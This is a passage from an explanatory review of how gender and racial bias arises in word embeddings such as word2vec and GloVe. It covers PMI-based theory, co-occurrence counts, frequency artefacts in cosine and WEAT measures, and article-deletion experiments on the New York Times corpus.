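The $p(w)$ terms cancel, so it makes no difference how common the word is. Dividing $p(w,\text{he})$ by $p(\text{he})$ gives $p(w\mid\text{he})$, the share of all the neighbours of "he" that are $w$, and the same goes for "she". What remains is

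$$w\cdot(c_{\text{he}}-c_{\text{she}})=\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{he})}{p(w\mid\text{she})}$$

This equation contains the pronouns' context vectors, whereas researchers measure bias with word vectors. The last step therefore needs an assumption, that every context vector is the matching word vector multiplied by the same number, $\lambda$. Then the word's position along the line is

$$\frac{w\cdot(v_{\text{he}}-v_{\text{she}})}{\|v_{\text{he}}-v_{\text{she}}\|}=\frac{1}{\lambda\,\|v_{\text{he}}-v_{\text{she}}\|}\,\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{he})}{p(w\mid\text{she})}$$

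The fraction in front of the logarithm is the same for every word, so a word's position is proportional to its association with the two pronouns, as Valentini, Rosati and colleagues define it. Here, however, positive values mean male.

In this idealised case, "engineer" leans male only if it makes up a larger share of the words around "he" than of those around "she". The invented corpus above had three times as many "he"s as "she"s, but its "engineer" would sit exactly at zero because it made up the same share of the words around each. If "engineer" instead had 900 neighbouring "he"s and 150 "she"s, it would be three times as common near "he" as chance predicts but only 1.5 times as common near "she", so it would lean male by log 2.

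The pronouns' frequencies do not quite cancel in the word2vec software. Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes that decoys are drawn in proportion to each word's frequency, but word2vec draws them in proportion to that frequency raised to the power of three-quarters. When the pronouns are the context words, this leaves a remainder equal to a quarter of the log of the ratio of their frequencies. In Wikipedia, "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she", so the remainder is 0.31. It could move every word towards "he" by the same amount, so it could not make "engineer" more male than "nurse". In GloVe, the frequencies cancel only if the learned terms $\tilde b$ match the logs of the pronouns' counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a conjecture that this is roughly true in practice.

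The result is also about positions along a line, not cosines. The cosine between "engineer" and "he" also depends on the length of the vector for "he", and a vector's length varies with how often its word appears.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), an earlier paper by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, calls the conditions behind the assumption about context vectors idealised, but argues that they can explain how the vectors behave without holding exactly. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) objects that arguments from exact compression are invalid for typical embeddings, whose vectors have far too few dimensions to reproduce the PMI table. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compares word2vec vectors for 10,000 common words with the vectors that a linear calculation from the PMI table predicts, and finds correlations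 mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. The PMI table is clearly a large part of the explanation, but individual words can be some way from their predicted positions.

More recent theory deals with short vectors directly. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on a 2025 result that models like word2vec learn the strongest patterns in a table very similar to PMI, and drop the weaker ones. If $r$ is the number of times more often than chance that two words occur together, the cells of this table contain

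$$\frac{2(r-1)}{r+1}$$

where PMI has $\log r$. At twice the chance rate the two are nearly equal, 0.67 against 0.69. But for a pair that never occurs the new formula gives −2, not minus infinity. A gender difference that runs through thousands of words ought to be among the stronger patterns and so survive the compression, although Karkada and colleagues studied months, years and places, not gender.

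### Occupations in four corpora

Tan and Celis's counts show how far raw numbers and associations can diverge. For the sentences that contained each pronoun, they also recorded what percentage contained a word for a stereotypically male or stereotypically female job, based on figures from the US Department of Labor. Multiplying these percentages by the pronoun totals gives the raw counts, and dividing one percentage by the other gives the association:

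| Corpus | Jobs | "He" sentences | "She" sentences | Raw count, he to she | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word | female | 1.52% | 2.28% | 2.2 to 1 | female, 1.5 times |
| One Billion Word | male | 3.40% | 2.12% | 5.3 to 1 | male, 1.6 times |
| Wikipedia | female | 3.39% | 3.39% | 3.4 to 1 | none |
| Wikipedia | male | 3.26% | 1.90% | 5.8 to 1 | male, 1.7 times |
| WebText | female | 1.13% | 1.74% | 2.0 to 1 | female, 1.5 times |
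| WebText | male | 2.35% | 1.55% | 4.7 to 1 | male, 1.5 times |
| BooksCorpus | female | 0.24% | 0.28% | 1.2 to 1 | female, 1.2 times |
| BooksCorpus | male | 0.51% | 0.32% | 2.2 to 1 | male, 1.6 times |

In the One Billion Word news corpus, about 82,000 sentences combine "he" with a stereotypically female job, and about 37,000 combine "she" with one. The total for "he" is higher only because "he" appears in 3.3 times as many sentences overall. A sentence with "she" is 1.5 times as likely to mention one of these jobs, and this ratio would determine where the vectors go. If the whole group of jobs were a single word, its log-ratio would be log(1.52/2.28), or −0.41, on the female side.

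The raw ratio is simply the product of the two skews:

$$\frac{\text{count(he, job)}}{\text{count(she, job)}}=\frac{\text{count(he)}}{\text{count(she)}}\times\frac{p(\text{job}\mid\text{he})}{p(\text{job}\mid\text{she})}$$

For male jobs in Wikipedia, this is 3.4 × 1.7 = 5.8. For female jobs, the second factor is 1, so the male lead comes entirely from Wikipedia having more sentences about men. Only the male jobs therefore contribute to the gap in Wikipedia's associations.

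Tan and Celis read the percentages differently, comparing the two kinds of job for each pronoun. In BooksCorpus, "she" appears more often with male jobs (0.32%) than with female ones (0.28%), so the stereotype seems to be missing for women. But this comparison depends on how common the job words are. If novels contain many more guards than receptionists, "she" will appear near more guards too. The log-ratio removes the effect of both the job word's frequency and the pronoun's, and by this measure the male jobs lean male in all four corpora, by a fairly steady factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

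These figures are for sentences, not windows, and they cover whole lists of jobs. A few common words can determine the total for a list, so Wikipedia's even score for female jobs does not mean that each job is neutral. "Nurse", for example, leaned strongly female in the 2014 copy.

### Direct and indirect association

So far the calculation has involved only first-order association, in which a job word and a pronoun appear near each other. Two words have a second-order association if they appear with the same other words, whether or not they ever appear near each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", whose vectors end up close together because writers use both words in contexts typical of cities.

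With perfect compression and matching context vectors, only first-order association would affect a word's position between "he" and "she". With short vectors, second-order association affects it too. Short vectors cannot store each of the 36 billion cells separately, so words with similar rows get similar vectors. Suppose that "midwife" often occurs near "she" and that "nurse" shares many of the other neighbours of "midwife". Then "nurse" will also move towards "she", even if the text rarely uses "nurse" near "she".

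Karkada and colleagues show how strong indirect association can be. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the 12 months form a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. In vectors of moderate length, the circle survived even after the researchers removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, which still indicate each month's place in the year. If gender works in the same way, deleting the sentences that contain both "nurse" and "she" would not be enough to make "nurse" neutral, because it would still occur near words such as "hospital matron" and "midwife".

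Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, looked for these indirect links in vectors trained on the English Wikipedia of August 2017. They broke down the similarity between each job and a list of gendered words to find which shared neighbours contributed most. The top five were "midwife", "nurse" itself, "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina" for "nurse", and "commanded", "capt", "quartermaster", "enlisted" and "Hugh" for "captain". Most of these words are not about gender by definition. "Captain" leans male partly because words like "commanded" and "enlisted" also appear near male words in Wikipedia.

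Rekabsaz and colleagues regard such words as contamination if the aim is to measure how far people see nurses as female. They accept that indirect links can matter for other purposes, such as measuring the association between girls and pink, which may arise through words for clothes. Indirect links are also part of the reason vectors lean as they do, so there is no reason to exclude them when explaining that lean.

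### Which kind tracks employment better?

To compare the two kinds of association, Rekabsaz and colleagues checked each against the percentage of women in American occupations. One set of figures covered 40 jobs and the other, from the census, covered 96. As the indirect measure they used the similarity between the vectors for jobs and for 28 female and 28 male words. This picks up direct association too, so they call it "high-order". For the direct measure, they used the PPMI table itself, or recovered an estimate of the original cells from the trained vectors by multiplying word vectors by context vectors. The rank correlations with employment were:

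| Source of the associations | Direct, 40 jobs | Similarity, 40 jobs | Direct, 96 jobs | Similarity, 96 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI table | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Word2vec (skip-gram) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GloVe | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The direct measure did better in five of the six comparisons, all except GloVe on the smaller set. An uncompressed table of direct associations also did better than similarity between word2vec vectors on both sets. The direct measure gave "nurse" and "housekeeper" a stronger female lean than similarity did.

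The differences in the table are less certain than they look. With 40 jobs, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.81. The best direct measure is also only partly direct, because Rekabsaz and colleagues recovered it from compressed vectors, in which words with similar neighbours have already influenced each other. This smoothing may be why the measure did better than the PPMI table.

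Using employment data to judge these measures assumes that gender bias in a corpus reflects the distribution of men and women in the real world. An earlier draft, *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018), states this assumption explicitly. If the lawyers described in Wikipedia are mostly men while many actual lawyers are women, a measure that describes Wikipedia accurately will match employment less well. A high correlation with employment is therefore evidence that a measure picks up something real, but it can't show which measure describes the text best.

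Later studies do not show a general advantage for direct association. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, found that some earlier measures of bias in embeddings had no correlation, or a negative one, with trends in American employment. Their own measure uses cosine similarity and correlated strongly, so similarity between vectors is not in itself the problem. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021), a revision of the paper in which Valentini, Rosati and colleagues proposed the PMI measure of association, compares the methods more directly. For the 2014 Wikipedia, the correlation with women's share of each occupation was 0.69 for PMI, 0.70 for GloVe and 0.70 for skip-gram. For a corpus of film and television subtitles, the figures were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.79.

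Vectors have a clear advantage with rare words. In the 2014 Wikipedia, "nurture" had a statistically significant PMI association with gender, while its rarer synonym "nourish" did not. "Nourish" occurred so rarely that it was impossible to tell whether it was neutral or there was too little data to detect an association. Vectors can fill such gaps by using data from words with similar neighbours.

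The near-identical Wikipedia correlations suggest that counts of direct neighbours contain about as much information on who does which job as the vectors do. This supports the claim that the vectors get their leanings from the text. Counts and vectors can still disagree on individual words, since two measures that each correlate 0.7 with employment need not correlate with each other at all. In the subtitles, for instance, "evil" leaned male by its direct neighbours but female by its vector.

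## Does the training method add bias that the text does not contain?

If compression were perfect, the counts would exactly determine a word's position between "he" and "she". Real vectors are too short to compress the counts perfectly, and researchers usually compare vectors using cosines, which depend on more than the counts. Either the compression or the cosine measurement could therefore make a word look more gendered than it is in the text.

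### Comparing Wikipedia with its vectors

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia. For each word, they calculated its actual position on the line from female to male and the position that the counts would predict if compression were perfect. They averaged both positions over the ten gendered pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used.

The predicted position is the word's log-ratio divided by a number that depends on the pair. For a male word $x$ and a female word $y$,

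$$\text{predicted position}=\frac{\text{log-ratio}}{\sqrt{\lambda}\,\sqrt{\alpha-\text{PMI}(x,y)-\log p(x,y)}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier that links word vectors to context vectors, and $\alpha$ is a constant specific to the training method. Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate both. They set $\lambda$ to 1 because earlier studies suggested a value near 1, and $\alpha$ to −1 because this best fitted the actual distances between the paired words.

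They compared 68 stereotyped words, 164 words that are gendered by definition, and 200 words drawn at random from the rest of the common vocabulary, which they expected to be neutral. Negative positions are female, and the averages ignore the sign:

| | Predicted from the text | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
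| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| **Average of 68 stereotyped words** | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| **Average of 164 words gendered by definition** | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 |
| **Average of 200 neutral words** | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The stereotyped words ended up 1.8 times as far from the middle as the counts predict, and the words gendered by definition 2.3 times as far. Both increases are statistically significant. The average for neutral words hardly changed, although individual words moved a lot. For example, "ballpark" lost most of its male lean, while "hormonal" became more female. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that skip-gram amplifies the gender associations of words that are stereotyped or gendered by definition, but does not make most words more gendered than they are in the text.

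### How far to trust the comparison

The size of the amplification depends on the estimate of $\lambda$. If the true value is below 1, every predicted position should be larger by the same factor. If that factor were 1.8, the stereotyped words would show no amplification, and the neutral words would have lost almost half their lean in training. But the contrast between the groups does not depend on $\lambda$. Stereotyped words are 2.0 times as gendered as neutral ones in the counts and 3.8 times in the vectors.

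The choice of words may exaggerate this contrast. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated analogies from the Google News vectors, and the 68 stereotyped words come from the analogies that crowdworkers judged to be stereotyped. This method selects words that training had already placed far from the middle in one set of vectors, so it probably favours words whose bias training amplifies. A list drawn up without looking at any vectors might show less amplification.

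Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order association, through which "nurse" picks up some of the female association of words like "midwife" in addition to its own. A neutral word like "speed" presumably shares neighbours with both female-associated and male-associated words, so their effects roughly cancel.

This is plausible, but they did not test it. Varying the length of the vectors would be one test, since longer vectors can reproduce more of the table and should amplify less. In *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, Rai and Awekar (2023) trained word2vec on Wikipedia at seven vector lengths, from 20 to 1,000 numbers. WEAT effect sizes tended to fall as the vectors got longer, with correlations of −0.84 for names and careers, −0.62 for mathematics and arts, and −0.56 for science and arts. With only seven lengths, the two weaker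 correlations could easily be due to chance. WEAT is also a poor measure of amplification, because doubling every word's lean leaves the effect size unchanged.

Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, found that average cosines with the gender direction also shrink as vectors gain dimensions, but so do cosines between randomly chosen words. They attribute the decline to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, not to any real reduction in bias.

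Rekabsaz and colleagues found that direct associations gave "nurse" a stronger female lean than similarity between vectors did. This does not contradict the amplification of "nurse", because they recovered the direct associations from the trained vectors and so were comparing two ways of reading the same vectors. Only Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the vectors with the text.

### Shuffling every word in Wikipedia

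Valentini and colleagues noticed that the gender lean of words in pretrained vectors varied with how common the words were, a pattern that had little to do with stereotypes. In GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male on average, while rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the 100 most common words leaned strongly male.

To test whether common words really occur in more male contexts, Valentini and colleagues made five copies of the 2021 Wikipedia with all the words in random order. In a shuffled copy, "nurse" is no more likely to occur near "she" than anywhere else, so no word has a real association with either gender. But every word is as frequent as before, so "he" still outnumbers "she" by 3.4 to one.

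They then trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on the shuffled copies. For each word, they subtracted its average cosine similarity with eight male words from its average cosine similarity with eight female words. Common words still leaned male. This lean grew with word frequency and was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. Only about 12,000 of the 222,000 vocabulary words are that common, but they make up most of any text. GloVe again gave rare words a female lean.

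A PMI measure calculated from the same shuffled copies showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout.

A companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022), shows how the lean arises. The researchers took skip-gram vectors trained on shuffled text, scaled them to equal length, and looked for the directions in which they differed most. The top two both tracked word frequency. Common words therefore point in similar directions, even if nothing in the text connects them. "He" is one of the most common words in Wikipedia, so other very common words tend to be closer to it than to "she". Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings they tried.

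Pronoun imbalance thus affects measured bias even though it cancels out of the log-ratio. It enters when a researcher subtracts one cosine from another, and it can make a common word look male regardless of its context. If Wikipedia had as many sentences about women as about men, and still described each the way it does now, this part of the measured bias should largely disappear.

### Are common words really male?

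The shuffling experiment casts doubt on a striking finding about GloVe vectors trained on web text. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, measured every common word against the same 16 gendered words that Valentini and colleagues used. The share that leaned male was:

| Commonest words | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
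| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

FastText is related to word2vec but also uses the parts of words, so "nurse" and "nursing" share some information. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues call the 77% direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English. But the cosine measure also produces a male lean that grows with word frequency when the text is shuffled, so the 77% could come partly or even mostly from "he" being more common than "she". Someone would have to shuffle the web corpus and repeat the count to separate the two explanations.

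Their findings about subject matter are more reliable, because frequency alone could not sort words by topic. The 1,000 most common words with a clear female lean included groups about cooking, beauty and fashion, and the male ones included groups about sport, engineering and war.

In the companion study, Valentini and colleagues also used real text to test the effect of frequency. They deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until the word occurred one million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, down from nearly 12 million. Because they chose the sentences at random, the remaining uses of "he" had much the same mix of neighbours as before. They then measured the lean of 4,384 words, using only "she" and "he".

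In skip-gram vectors, only the very common words shifted, becoming more female as "he" became rarer. In fastText, words of every frequency shifted, and all of them leaned female once "he" was rare enough. GloVe was the most erratic. When "he" was very rare, "war" and "battle" appeared more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could appear more male than "wrestler". These cases are extreme, since no ordinary corpus has so few uses of "he", but they show that frequency can change how words rank by gender as well as shift them all together.

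They suggest either choosing male and female words with similar average frequencies or duplicating documents before training until the two sets are equally common. Contextual embeddings also have a frequency problem, though it seems to be in the opposite direction. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of common words, compared with human judgements.

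### Two proofs against WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues had already given a mathematical reason to distrust cosines. Suppose that compression is perfect and that the text associates "door" equally with "he" and "she". The vector for "door" then has the same dot product with both pronouns. But a cosine also depends on the vectors' lengths, which vary with how common the words are. If the dot product is 2 and the vectors for "door", "he" and "she" have lengths of 4, 5 and 4, the cosines are

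$$\cos(\text{door},\text{he})=\frac{2}{4\times5}=0.10\qquad \cos(\text{door},\text{she})=\frac{2}{4\times4}=0.125$$

"Door" now seems to lean female. The cosines would be equal only if the two pronouns were equally common or the dot product were zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the problem often goes unnoticed because male and female counterparts usually have similar frequencies. This is roughly true of "boy" and "girl" in Wikipedia, but not of "he" and "she".

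Their second proof concerns WEAT with a single target word on each side. If the two words have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the effect size is their difference divided by their standard deviation. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm2$$

The effect size is always the maximum, however small the difference between the scores. For example, with "womanly" and "manly" as the attributes, the effect size is 2 even though the scores of "dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.001.

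A researcher can therefore get either answer by choosing the attributes. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0.

The p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. Two words can be assigned to two sides in only two ways, so the p-value must be 0 or 0.5. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used eight words on each side for mathematics, science and arts, which makes a low p-value much harder to contrive.

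Ethayarajh and colleagues say that these flaws make WEAT systematically overestimate bias, but the first proof shows only that WEAT can be wrong. A difference in frequency could also hide a real association by shifting the score in the opposite direction. If it shifts all the target words equally, the effect size doesn't change. Frequency matters most when one set of target words is more common than the other.

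Even with longer lists, WEAT's p-value doesn't depend on how often the words occur together in the corpus, so a score based on three sentences counts as much as one based on 3,000. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) re-examined several standard tests with a model that allows for variation between individual words. It usually found no strong reason to infer a systematic bias with lists as short as those researchers normally use.

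### Names on Twitter

Differences in word frequency have produced misleading results in research on racial bias. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. The researchers trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each one. For each area, they used WEAT to measure how strongly the vectors linked typically white names with pleasant words and typically Black names with unpleasant ones, compared with the opposite pairing.

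They compared the scores with local data on prejudice and segregation. These are the standardised coefficients, first without controls and then with three different sets of controls:

| Compared with WEAT | No controls | Share of Black residents | Income, education, region etc. | Frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Stated preference for white people | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
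| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The first two rows seem to support WEAT, since areas with more bias in their tweets also had more biased residents. In the other three rows the relationship is reversed, and areas with more bias in their tweets had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation.

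Word frequency can explain both patterns. Pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones in ordinary language, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, so a rare name ends up closer to unpleasant words. In areas with few Black residents, people tweet typically Black names less often, so the WEAT score is higher regardless of what they say about Black people.

Once van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones, none of the five relationships was still statistically significant. They conclude that WEAT was only a noisy measure of how rare the names were. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because with 214 areas, a true coefficient of about 0.1 could easily fail to reach significance. But all five relationships had been significant with the standard controls, so a researcher who used only those would have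 reported an association between racist language and racial attitudes that was probably spurious.

### One corpus, several sets of vectors

If bias in the vectors came only from the text, every training method would produce the same bias from the same text. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) ran WEAT on vectors that three methods produced from English Wikipedia. One was CBOW, a version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours.

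| Association tested | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Science with male words, arts with female | 0.39 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| European-American names pleasant, African-American names unpleasant | −0.28 | 1.16 | −0.09 |

All three methods give similar results for careers and mathematics. The results differ for science, where the CBOW result is not statistically significant, and for race, where only GloVe shows the association. Two other versions of the racial test also found the association only in GloVe. Lauscher and Glavaš suspect that the differences come from how each method processes the text. Frequency could also explain them, since GloVe is the most sensitive to it, but they did not test this.

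Differences in training settings or software may matter as much as the method. Rai and Awekar also trained fastText on Wikipedia, and their average for names and careers was −0.49, compared with 1.83 here. A few years of Wikipedia edits are very unlikely to have reversed the association, so a difference in settings or an error is a more likely cause.

Mirzaev and colleagues found that the average cosine between occupations and the gender direction varied more with the number of dimensions in the vectors than with the corpus. Changing the number of dimensions could change which of Twitter and Wikipedia had the higher average. The ranking of occupations within a corpus was more stable, at least in vectors with 128 or more dimensions. The average of 0.08 for the Google News vectors is therefore weak evidence of how biased the news is, unless it is compared with the average for vectors trained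 in the same way.

### Text, compression and measurement

The text is the main source of the differences in gender association between words. Word frequency and compression into short vectors don't explain why "nurse" leans female and "captain" leans male. Compression can amplify such contrasts, but shuffled text has none to amplify. Direct counts and vectors also agree about occupations in Wikipedia, which supports this.

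Compression makes some of these differences larger. In the Wikipedia comparison, it nearly doubled the gap between stereotyped and neutral words, although the choice of words may have inflated the figure. Compression uses indirect associations already in the text, so the increase still depends on what people wrote.

Measuring with cosines explains at least part of the general male lean of common words, and probably at least part of the link between tweets and racial attitudes. We can't give these contributions as shares of one total, because Ethayarajh and colleagues measured positions along a line while Valentini and colleagues measured differences between cosines. But comparing two equally common occupations gives much better evidence about the text than counting how many words lean male.

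## Which documents produce the bias, and does removing them remove it?

Apart from some experiments on word frequency, the evidence so far compares a text with the vectors trained on it. If the text causes the bias, changing its content about women and men should change the vectors. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* by deleting articles from two corpora and training new vectors on the rest.

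Brunet and colleagues used two corpora. One was the Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic vocabulary, with 29,344 articles and 17 million words. The other was the *New York Times* from 1987 to 2007, with 1.4 million articles and 976 million words. They measured bias with a WEAT that compares four lists of eight words each. The science list includes "physics", "nasa" and "astronomy", the arts list includes "poetry" and "dance", the male list includes "he" and "his", and the female list includes "she" and "hers".

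The *Times* articles associate occupations with gender. *Sources of Bias*, a lecture by Pitassi and Zemel (2019), gives the ratio of "he" to "she" near several words in this corpus. The ratio is 3.53 for all words together, 6.25 for "engineer" and 0.55 for "nurse". After adjusting for how common each pronoun is, "engineer" is 1.8 times as likely to occur near "he" as near "she", and "nurse" is 6.4 times as likely to occur near "she" as near "he".

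### One article's contribution

Brunet and colleagues define an article's contribution to the bias as the change in effect size when they delete it:

$$\Delta_k B=B(\text{whole corpus})-B(\text{corpus without article }k)$$

Here $B$ is the WEAT effect size of vectors trained on the corpus in brackets. If the effect size is 1.140 with an obituary and 1.136 without it, the obituary contributes 0.004, or about 0.35% of the total. An article that links women with science can contribute a negative amount, because the effect size would be higher without it.

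Measuring each article's effect on the bias directly would mean training 1.4 million sets of vectors, each with one article left out. GloVe also starts from random numbers, so its results vary between runs. Retraining on exactly the same *Times* articles gave effect sizes with a standard deviation of 0.124, enough to hide the effect of any single article.

Brunet and colleagues therefore estimated each article's contribution to the bias without retraining. GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts for a corpus, $X$, is the sum of the tables for its articles, so a program can delete article $k$ by subtracting that article's table, $X^{(k)}$, from $X$.

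The harder step is to work out which vectors GloVe would have learned from the new table. For this they used influence functions. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning. Training adjusts the vectors to minimize the error, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Deleting an article shifts the bowl slightly, which leaves the ball on a slope. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the approximate distance to the new lowest point. If the slope is 0.6 and the curvature is 2, the lowest point is about 0.3 away.

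For the vector $w_i$ of word $i$, the same calculation is

$$w_i^{\text{new}}\approx w_i-H_i^{-1}\left[g_i\!\left(X-X^{(k)}\right)-g_i(X)\right]$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of GloVe's error with respect to $w_i$, and $H_i$ is a table of curvatures called the Hessian. Multiplying by its inverse is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature.

A full Hessian for the *Times* vectors would have about 86 million rows and as many columns, far too many to compute. Brunet and colleagues avoided it by treating GloVe's context vectors and its other learned terms as fixed. Each word's vector then depends only on its own row of counts, so its Hessian is only 200 by 200. WEAT uses only 32 words, so for each article they estimated new vectors only for whichever of those words occur in it, then recalculated the effect size.

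### Checking the estimates by retraining

To check the estimates, Brunet and colleagues deleted sets of articles large enough for the effect to stand out from random variation. The sets contained the articles with the largest estimated contributions in either direction, and ranged from 10 to 1,000 articles for Wikipedia and from 100 to 10,000 for the *Times*. They then trained five new sets of GloVe vectors on each reduced corpus. They did this for the science and arts test and for a second WEAT, which compares musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words.

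The estimates closely matched the results of retraining, with a squared correlation ($r^2$) between 0.986 and 0.997 for the four combinations of corpus and test. Each figure comes from only ten sets of articles, chosen to have large effects in opposite directions, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

When deletion reversed the bias, the estimates ranked the sets correctly but were too small, which a high $r^2$ doesn't rule out. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same pattern in simple classifiers. When they removed groups of up to a quarter of the training data, the predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small. They also proved that neither the high correlation nor the underestimation has to hold in general.

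Deleting 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, was enough to reverse the GloVe effect, so that the science words became more female than the arts words. Brunet and colleagues give the effect sizes after deleting 10,000 articles, or 0.7%:

| *Times* articles used for training | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| Without the 10,000 that most increase the bias | −1.27 | 0.11 |
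| Without the 10,000 that most reduce the bias | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Brunet and colleagues chose the articles for their effect on GloVe, but deleting them almost eliminated the bias in word2vec too, so the articles' influence is not limited to one training method. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies hardly changed, which suggests that the deletions did not damage the vectors in general.

This is strong evidence that the text causes this bias, because changing the articles reversed the result while the training method stayed the same. A change in the balance of "he" and "she" is unlikely to explain the reversal, since removing 0.7% of the articles can hardly change a ratio of 3.53 to one.

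### Do simple counts find the same articles?

A simpler way to choose articles is to measure the bias in the PPMI table itself, before and after subtracting each article's counts. Brunet and colleagues compared this with influence functions on Wikipedia. They deleted the articles that each method picked as increasing the bias most, and retrained GloVe:

| Articles deleted | Change in effect size, chosen by influence functions | Change in effect size, chosen by PPMI |
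|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | −4% |
| 30 | −57% | −23% |
| 100 | −147% | −50% |
| 300 | −187% | −67% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the bias reversed. Influence functions did better at every size, but the tenfold difference in the first row exaggerates their advantage. The standard deviation of the Wikipedia effect size between training runs was 16% of its average, so a change of 4% could easily be chance. With 300 articles, the difference is less than threefold.

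The comparison also favours influence functions because it tests both methods on GloVe. Influence functions estimate how the new counts will change the GloVe embedding, while the PPMI method doesn't take GloVe into account. Still, the comparison shows that people looking for the sources of bias in an embedding could miss many of them if they rely on co-occurrence counts alone.

### Astronomers, oestrogen and an events guide

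For the science and arts test, Brunet and colleagues list the 25 *Times* articles that increase the bias most and the 25 that decrease it most. The article that increases it most is an obituary of Kaj Aage Strand, an astronomer at the US Naval Observatory. The list also includes several more obituaries of male scientists and a report on the new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men.

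Many of the articles that reduce the bias include interviews with women who are doctors or scientists. The top-ranked article is about a study of hormone therapy, and the second, "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", is about the gap in pay and recognition. Three others have "estrogen" in the title.

Most of these articles change the bias in the direction their subject would suggest. One exception is a guide to events on Long Island, which increases the bias even though it mentions an astronomy evening hosted by a group for women in science. Two or three articles seem to have nothing to do with science, art or gender.

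Some influential articles contain none of the 16 science and arts words but use synonyms for them alongside male or female words. These articles presumably affect the bias through indirect association.

### A few articles or a few words?

The reversal alone doesn't show that a small number of articles produce the bias and the rest of the newspaper is neutral. If a referendum has 505,000 votes for and 495,000 against, removing 10,001 votes for, about 1% of the total, reverses the result, even though every vote counts equally.

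Brunet and colleagues also removed articles at random. Removing 10,000 random *Times* articles did not significantly change either bias in any of six trials. Across both corpora, two of 36 random sets had a significant effect, about as many as expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold, compared with 38 of the 40 chosen sets. The effect therefore depends on which articles are removed, not just on the loss of text. The random deletions don't establish whether the bias is concentrated in relatively few articles, because they would also have little effect if thousands of articles each contributed a little.

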